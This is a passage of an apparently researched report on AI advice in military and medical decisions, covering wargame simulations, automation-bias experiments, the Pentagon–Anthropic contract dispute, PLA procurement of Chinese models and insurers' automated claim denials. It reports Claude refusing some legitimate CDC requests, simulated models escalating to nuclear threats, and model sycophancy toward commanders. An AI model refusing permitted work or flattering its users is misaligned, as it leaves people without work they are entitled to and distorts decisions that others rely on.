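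The objection applies differently to using such games for research. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that running many simulated crises could expose weak assumptions before anyone tests them in reality, while people still make the decisions. This could be valuable because there have been few real nuclear crises. But if simulated leaders never make concessions, a researcher could run a thousand games and easily draw the wrong conclusion that compromise is hopeless, even though both sides made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis. Payne says the simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

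### How people respond to the advice

None of these simulations includes a person who receives advice and then decides. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested that situation with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the advice was correct.

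Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. With AI advice, the people who knew least about AI changed it about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some knowledge and experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they recognize its limits as they learn more. The pattern fits this explanation, but the measure combines good and bad advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

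A newer experiment separates the two. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. About half of the advice was right, so the rates roughly double when counting only rounds with wrong advice, to an estimated 8.3% and 18.2% after statistical adjustment.

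Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and military decisions may explain the gap, although they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups may differ in motivation or other ways. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. There is more direct evidence of good judgement among the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

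Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, though it would make too little trust a far bigger problem than too much if it were right. They say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it can have excluded very few rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were apparently counted as rejecting correct advice.

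People sometimes reject a machine that is right, with terrible results. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure, trusting a machine that is wrong. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Training that only tells soldiers to be sceptical of software could prevent accidents like those involving the Patriot but make ones like the Vincennes more likely.

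Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the participants were cadets, and there is no comparable experiment with the mid-career staff who approve targets. The cadets also made only ten decisions, with no lives at risk, which is very different from working at the end of a long shift. Most importantly for a case like Minab, the experiment tested only whether people follow wrong advice. It could not test whether they overlook a problem because the software has not warned them, which Bloomberg's sources said happened to some of Central Command's staff.

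### From workable plans to escalation

A good score in DASH is weak evidence that a commander can trust an AI's advice on escalation. In a planning test, most of the requirements are known in advance. A judge can check whether a bomber has enough fuel and whether its weapon works through cloud. Software has an advantage here because it is fast and keeps track of every number in the briefing. In a crisis, the result depends on how an opponent interprets a move, which the briefing doesn't contain. Jensen and colleagues did not define correct answers for their scenarios, partly because experts can disagree sharply about them.

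One of Payne's games illustrates the difference. Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out. Claude recalled this correctly in its written reasoning, but interpreted it as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

A plan can also pass a viability test and still be dangerous. Suppose a tool proposes a raid on an enemy radar, with enough fuel, suitable weapons and a safe route. If the radar also warns of nuclear attack, the enemy's leaders may think the raid is the start of one. The plan would score well unless the judges also considered how the enemy would react. A planning tool can therefore influence escalation even if no one asks it about nuclear weapons.

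Human review is likely to help less with such questions too. In the aircraft task, anyone who doubted the AI could look again at the wings and tail, and some people still followed bad advice. An officer has no picture to check when a model predicts that an opponent will back down. A tool's good record could make review even less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Staff who have seen a tool produce hundreds of workable plans may be less careful when they ask it whether to strike at all. To test this, researchers would have to give officers both good and bad advice from a model during a simulated crisis and measure how often they notice the bad advice.

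## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Tests can show that an AI gives unreliable advice, but someone still has to decide what the military may use it for. In the United States, Congress can set limits by law, the Pentagon by policy, and companies by contract. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

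### Two restrictions in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work. The most detailed public account of what happened next is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits Anthropic brought.

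Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. Pentagon staff could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without human intervention. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and relied on the Pentagon to keep its word, because the delivered model ran on systems where the company could not see what the Pentagon asked it to do.

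Anthropic's limits also left most military delegation to AI unrestricted. The restriction on weapons prohibited the fourth step, where the AI acts alone, but it did not prevent Claude from helping staff prepare target lists in Maven, as long as people approved the strikes.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new portal for the whole department. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two restrictions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In a subsection on responsible AI, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism".

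Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential to the military.

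Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still connected to the military's targeting software.

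### What US rules require without the contract

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

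The directive therefore permits weapons at the fourth step of delegation. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

The 2023 version still appears to be in force as of December 2026, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without a vote in Congress. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore has no guarantee that the directive will stay as it is.

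The directive covers weapons because it aims to prevent failures that lead to unintended attacks. A program that ranks buildings for a planner doesn't fire anything, so the directive does not specify how long the planner must examine the ranking or what other evidence to consult. At Minab, for example, people had formally selected the target, however much they relied on Maven. The law of war and targeting doctrine still require people to verify targets, whether an analyst or a program proposed them.

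Anthropic's restriction was stricter than the directive because it kept Claude out of autonomous weapons altogether. But like the directive, it did not limit how far officers could rely on Claude's advice.

### Two courts and two laws

A brief by Anthropic (2026) explains that the Pentagon designated the company under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, because Congress was worried about covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

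The timing weakened the government's case. The Northern District of California found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael had also led the negotiations with Anthropic, and on 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

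The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and concerns a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims that Lin had accepted.

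Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

Much of the practical disagreement between the courts is about how broad the punishment is. Lin's order still stands, but it never required the Pentagon to use Claude. In the California case, the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as he had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers said contractors could use Claude for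 work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it to write software for a national security system unless the department separately objected.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that only this court can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so its ruling applies nationwide (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

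The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a forecast on. The court does not appear to have decided since.

### Could a supplier hold up a lawful operation?

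Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in the California case contradicts this. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving.

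Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic could secretly build its moral and political views into a model before delivery. Testing might miss this, because no test covers every situation. But testing has the same limit for every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" AI.

A company's choices can also obstruct lawful work even if it has no secret plan to do so. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version of the model. Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. Nobody in the case presented evidence of malice, but a refusal is a problem for a military user in a hurry, whatever its cause.

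The government's contractual argument is stronger than its technical one. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. An officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company's approval. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which sides with the government, Joel Thayer argues more generally that operations become uncertain when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*; Thayer, 2026).

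This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The administration's conduct also makes its fears less convincing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that while government lawyers defended the designation in May, officials were working out how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, against cyber threats.

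Hegseth also objected on principle, accusing Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and saying that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president, which is a good reason not to let companies make military policy, but it doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe. And where Congress has passed no specific law, "any lawful use" lets the executive branch set most of its own limits. Anthropic's terms were a check from outside the government, but a weak one, because they lasted only until the Pentagon objected.

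### Are the models reliable enough?

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He based this on Anthropic's training and testing of its models. Lin could decide the court case without ruling on how well Claude would perform, so the case did not test Amodei's judgement.

Independent research gives some support for caution. In the simulated crises, models often changed their recommendation when researchers repeated the question. But those experiments tested models as advisers, a use Anthropic was willing to allow the military. Recognising a vehicle and steering towards it is a different task, and Ukrainian drones already use specialised software for the last part of it. Claude's unreliability is a reason not to let it control weapons, but it doesn't settle whether other software should.

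Later models may also prove reliable in realistic tests. The argument would then no longer hold, and Anthropic would have to drop the restriction or defend it on moral grounds.

The restriction on surveillance has a different basis. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it mainly argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. If an agency lawfully holds millions of scattered records, its analysts could never read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person. A more capable model would increase this concern.

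Here Anthropic was asking for a limit stricter than current law. That is more a political judgement than a technical warning, and Congress would be the natural body to make it. The former officials complained that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have the capability for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use that capability lawfully.

### Replacing Claude on classified networks

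In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell at the beginning of September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that Maven and Palantir's other work had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

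The Pentagon thus replaced the language model in its main targeting software in at most about six months, partly during a war. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, "way faster" than both. He was not a neutral judge, and he gave no test results. He also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can move work to another if one refuses a use, so no single company can block that use.

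It is less clear what the other companies agreed to. The January strategy required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and Hegseth told Amodei that no other supplier had objected. This suggests that OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted it, though their contracts may differ. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", though OpenAI is a competitor of his company. A company could accept the clause and still train its model to refuse certain requests, so even someone who read the full contracts would not know everything a model will do.

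### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff are more likely to use a language model on GenAI.mil than in Maven. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials had planned to include Claude until the dispute. The models on the portal may process sensitive but not classified information. The portal's version of ChatGPT is for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

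The Pentagon intends the portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. These are potential users, so the figure is not comparable to Maven's 100,000 actual users.

Accounts from individual officials suggest that use is uneven. One told DefenseScoop that staff could not bring a document to a meeting in the official's office unless they had run it through AI. Another said that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, and attributed the difference to the portal's limits, such as not being able to access email or build agents. Yet in July, the GenAI.mil task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so some staff may have had tools that others lacked.

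In most of these uses, the AI only provides information or writes drafts, which is the first step of delegation. Requiring every document to go through AI involves the AI in many more decisions without giving it authority over any of them.

### What the Super Intelligence Office stopped publishing

The Super Intelligence Office, which signed the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, also runs Maven for the Pentagon and leads Agent Network. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until an executive order in September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not change the law or mean that the office has more advanced technology.

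The office redesigned its website at the same time. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in late November that the leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and his principal deputy. Earlier versions had named other officials and their positions. The site also no longer included basic information about the office's priorities and structure.

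Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme. An anonymous source said Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post and that several other senior positions were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said reorganising an office was normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

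## China's military: AI advice and the commander's authority

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), give no figure comparable to the Pentagon's published count of Maven users. Researchers have to work from public tenders, papers by military engineers, the PLA's newspaper and the speeches of Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the armed forces.

These sources are evidence of different things. Speeches show the leadership's priorities. In his report to the Party congress of October 2022, for example, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". A journal article may describe a working system or only an idea. A tender shows that a unit wanted a product, and a contract award shows that it agreed to buy one, but neither shows that an officer has relied on the product in a decision.

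### Requests, contracts and experiments

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software that would forecast unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. At least one was for a system to help commanders plan their response to "major international and domestic events", and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking targets, which are the steps before anyone chooses a weapon.

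Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The PLA published the requests partly to attract companies that had never worked with it, and the collection contains no classified documents, so it may leave out the most important command software. The researchers' interpretations are also hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers do not cite individual ones.

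There is less evidence of what the PLA has bought. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where the same researchers work, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from those two years. That is about one award for every three requests, but the PLA may not publish every award, so it didn't necessarily drop the other projects. In an older set of public contracts from 2020, command-and-control systems and automated targeting software were among the least common purchases, and most of those systems seemed designed to support human decisions. The mix may have changed since large language models became widespread. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* names private companies that won PLA contracts involving the Chinese model DeepSeek. The security company Recorded Future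 (2025) concludes that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work.

There is even less evidence of testing. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and target acquisition, but this is also based on procurement requests. In an investigation published by BusinessWorld, Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and could not establish whether all the products had been built. Reuters also reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison can't be with careful human planning. The claim also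 doesn't establish the quality of the system's assessments.

US assessments differ on how much of this is already in use. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in April 2026 that China's military was already using AI to increase its combat power (The Washington Times, 2026). According to a summary on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought that leading Chinese language models could support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely. Both could be right if specialised software already finds ships in satellite images while language models are still being tested.

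Chinese military writers advocate much more than this. The Jamestown Foundation found PLA experts who want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain of command, from sensors to headquarters. The tenders show only scattered attempts to carry out parts of that plan.

### DeepSeek and Qwen on military networks

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation, mainly of American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The committees also examined PLA purchasing records. The table shows the notices described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

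| Date | What the PLA sought | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Qwen |
| May 2026 | Models to develop software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
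| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range, where staff practise attacks on computer systems | DeepSeek |

Only the January notice directly concerns command, and it was for servers to support development, not a finished tool. The May document was only a request for comments on a proposed project. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

The PLA had already sought a similar cyber range in March 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. That notice, from a unit in Anhui Province, also named DeepSeek and used the same two phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Sixteen months later, the PLA may have been buying a second range, still trying to buy the first, or copying a standard specification. The paper also describes a request for a DeepSeek-based system to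 command a group of unmanned vehicles. This comes closer to delegating military decisions, though it is unclear how much the model would decide.

McFaul and Bresnick write that their findings show the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". Requests alone don't establish deployment, and both writers concede elsewhere in the article that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

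The PLA can use these models without their developers' help. DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract with the Pentagon, but a company that has released a model's weights can't take them back. A tender that names DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that the company is cooperating. The US State Department claims that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to Taipei Times (2025). The House committees report that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the company and the unit, but don't say what the visitors discussed.

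The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of US federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress military links. Two days earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another congressional body, reported that China's military was seeking Nvidia's best chips but that export controls had left China with much less computing power than the United States (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

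### The doctrine that the commander decides

The PLA's stated position is that AI assists and a human commander makes the final decision. *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, has repeated this for years. Under that position, software may sort data and draft options, which puts it on the first or second step of delegation. The newspaper also describes commanders who give machines limited autonomy but can still intervene, so the doctrine leaves room for the third step.

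Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted articles that explicitly leave the final decision on operations using AI to the commander. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. AI-related articles rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the number affirming the commander's authority rose from about 4.7 to 6.1 per 100 articles on AI. Most of the increase therefore reflects heavier coverage of AI, but the doctrine hasn't faded as enthusiasm for AI has grown.

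Lim searched for keywords and nearby phrases, so the counts measure how often the newspaper uses a certain framing, not the argument of each article. Because nothing appears in the newspaper without official authorisation, it is good evidence of the position the institution has committed to, but not of what officers believe or do.

The newspaper's main reason for the doctrine is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Unlike Anthropic's objection that Claude was too unreliable to control weapons, this reason would still apply if models became more reliable.

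### Two effects of distrust

In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The only one left of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 was Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

Lim argues that the purges and the turn to AI are responses to the same problem, an army whose competence Xi does not fully trust. Probasco and colleagues also write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The Chinese military press calls these weaknesses the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

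Software could help leaders who distrust such officers to supervise them. If a brigade commander advises against an attack, headquarters may not know whether the enemy is too strong or the commander is too timid. A shared system could show headquarters the sensor data the commander saw, the options the software proposed and the one the commander chose. Leaders could then question the commander's decision or make it themselves.

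But the same distrust is a reason not to let a machine decide. The Party controls the army through political commissars who serve alongside commanders, Party committees that take the major decisions, and inspectors who can investigate disobedient officers. These controls don't work on an algorithm. Machine advice is also harder to inspect than it seems, because a leader can read a language model's recommendation without learning what produced it. If units send false reports to headquarters, the software will base its advice on them.

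These arguments are compatible, since distrust could lead to more machine advice at headquarters while a person keeps the final say. Field officers would then lose authority to leaders in Beijing rather than to the software. The doctrine would not prevent this, because "the commander decides" does not specify which commander. The purges make the arrangement riskier because they remove people experienced enough to recognise a bad plan, whether a person or software wrote it.

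China's leadership is secretive, so the motives described here are inferred from its purges and what it has bought. Commanders everywhere want faster analysis, and the PLA might be buying the same software even if Xi trusted every general.

### Models that agree with the commander

On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article called this a "severe threat" and blamed the way developers train models, including their use of human feedback. If people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, training on those ratings can teach a model to agree with its users.

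An officer who already favours an attack might therefore get an assessment that exaggerates the attack's chances of success and leaves out the alternatives. The article warned that such distortions would make miscalculations, losses and collateral damage more likely. It also said that generative AI was rapidly entering command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming. This is better evidence of actual use than a tender because it comes from the army's own newspaper, but it is still only a general statement.

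Sycophancy weakens the case for using AI to check on officers. If the software only repeats an officer's view, a superior may mistake their agreement for two independent opinions. Reviewers may have made a similar mistake with Maven's recommendation at Minab. Xi would face the same problem if his generals are afraid to contradict him, because software that also agrees with him would not give him an independent opinion.

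### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's summary, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's summary included the same points. Neither summary is a treaty, and neither defines human control or provides for inspections.

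The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention software that warns of an incoming missile, predicts what the other side intends or ranks possible responses, although any of these could influence the decision. It also leaves out conventional strikes, where the United States has used AI most.

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its official account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase covers AI in general and does not mention weapons.

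US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that this agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. As Bessent described it, the agreement would cover far more decisions than the 2024 statement but demand less of the people making them, since even an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a target list is involved in the decision.

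## Medical decisions: insurance denials and prescription renewals

US health insurance rules often require a clinician to make or review any refusal of treatment, much as China's stated doctrine leaves the final decision on an attack to a commander. The effects of such rules are easier to study in health care, because lawsuits and public-records requests have produced the kind of figures that armed forces keep secret. At the insurer Cigna, doctors signed refusals that software had proposed. In six states, Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, now lets software approve requests for treatment but not refuse them on its own. Utah has gone furthest on paper, with a trial in which an AI is meant to renew prescriptions by itself.

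### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per refusal

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used a system called PxDx to check bills for treatment. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described how it worked, drawing on interviews with former employees. An algorithm compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for that illness and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without seeing the patients' records. The matching doesn't require frontier AI, since a list of permitted combinations would be enough.

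Internal documents reviewed by ProPublica show that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would allow less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor had done nothing else for 160 working hours. A former Cigna doctor said "We literally click and submit", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

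Cigna rejected these claims on medical grounds, although The Hospitalist reports that the company says it uses technology to verify coding. A doctor has little to add if a clinic has entered the wrong code. Doctors may also have used their judgement earlier, when someone drew up the list of acceptable tests. But a general list cannot allow for a patient who had an unusual reason for needing a test, and somebody would have had to open the file to find that reason.

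Formally, a doctor made every refusal, which is the second step of delegation. In practice, Cigna was close to the fourth step, because nobody can spot a reason to stop a refusal after looking at a claim for 1.2 seconds. Former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay the bill rather than appeal.

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023, arguing that it had broken state insurance rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The court does not appear to have decided whether Cigna's reviews met that standard.

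### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict forecasts

The case against UnitedHealth concerns its nH Predict tool, which forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, such as a stay in a nursing home. The plaintiffs belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money as an alternative to traditional Medicare. They allege that the company used the forecasts to stop paying for care while patients still needed it.

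*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that members paid premiums for insurance and for a proper review of their claims, and that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of that review. UnitedHealth's health services business, Optum, denies this. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson said that the tool was not used to make coverage decisions, which followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. Optum describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what assistance a patient may need.

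Optum says nH Predict only informs decisions, which would put it on the first step, while the plaintiffs say it made them. Who is right depends on what happened to employees who departed from the forecast. If the software predicts 17 days in a nursing home and a manager expects staff to stay close to that number, the forecast effectively limits coverage, even though the software never issued a denial.

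Evidence on this point may exist but is not yet public. In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. UnitedHealth has also made three arguments that do not concern the accuracy of the forecasts: that federal Medicare law displaces the claims, that the patients did not finish the official appeals process, and that they sued the wrong party, according to the two sides' *Joint Status Report* (2025).

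The case has moved slowly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action, almost three years after the first complaint. The court does not appear to have ruled since on whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members. Several plaintiffs are estates. William Hull and Carol Clemens were still suing in their own names in February 2026, but by September representatives of their estates had replaced them.

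### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 2023 complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of members appeal. It presents the reversal rate as the tool's error rate. Members of Congress reasoned similarly about Medicare Advantage as a whole in a June 2026 letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They cited government inspectors' findings that appeals overturned 75% of denials in one study and 95% in another, which covered care after a hospital stay. They took the 75% as a sign that the original denials were "often unfounded".

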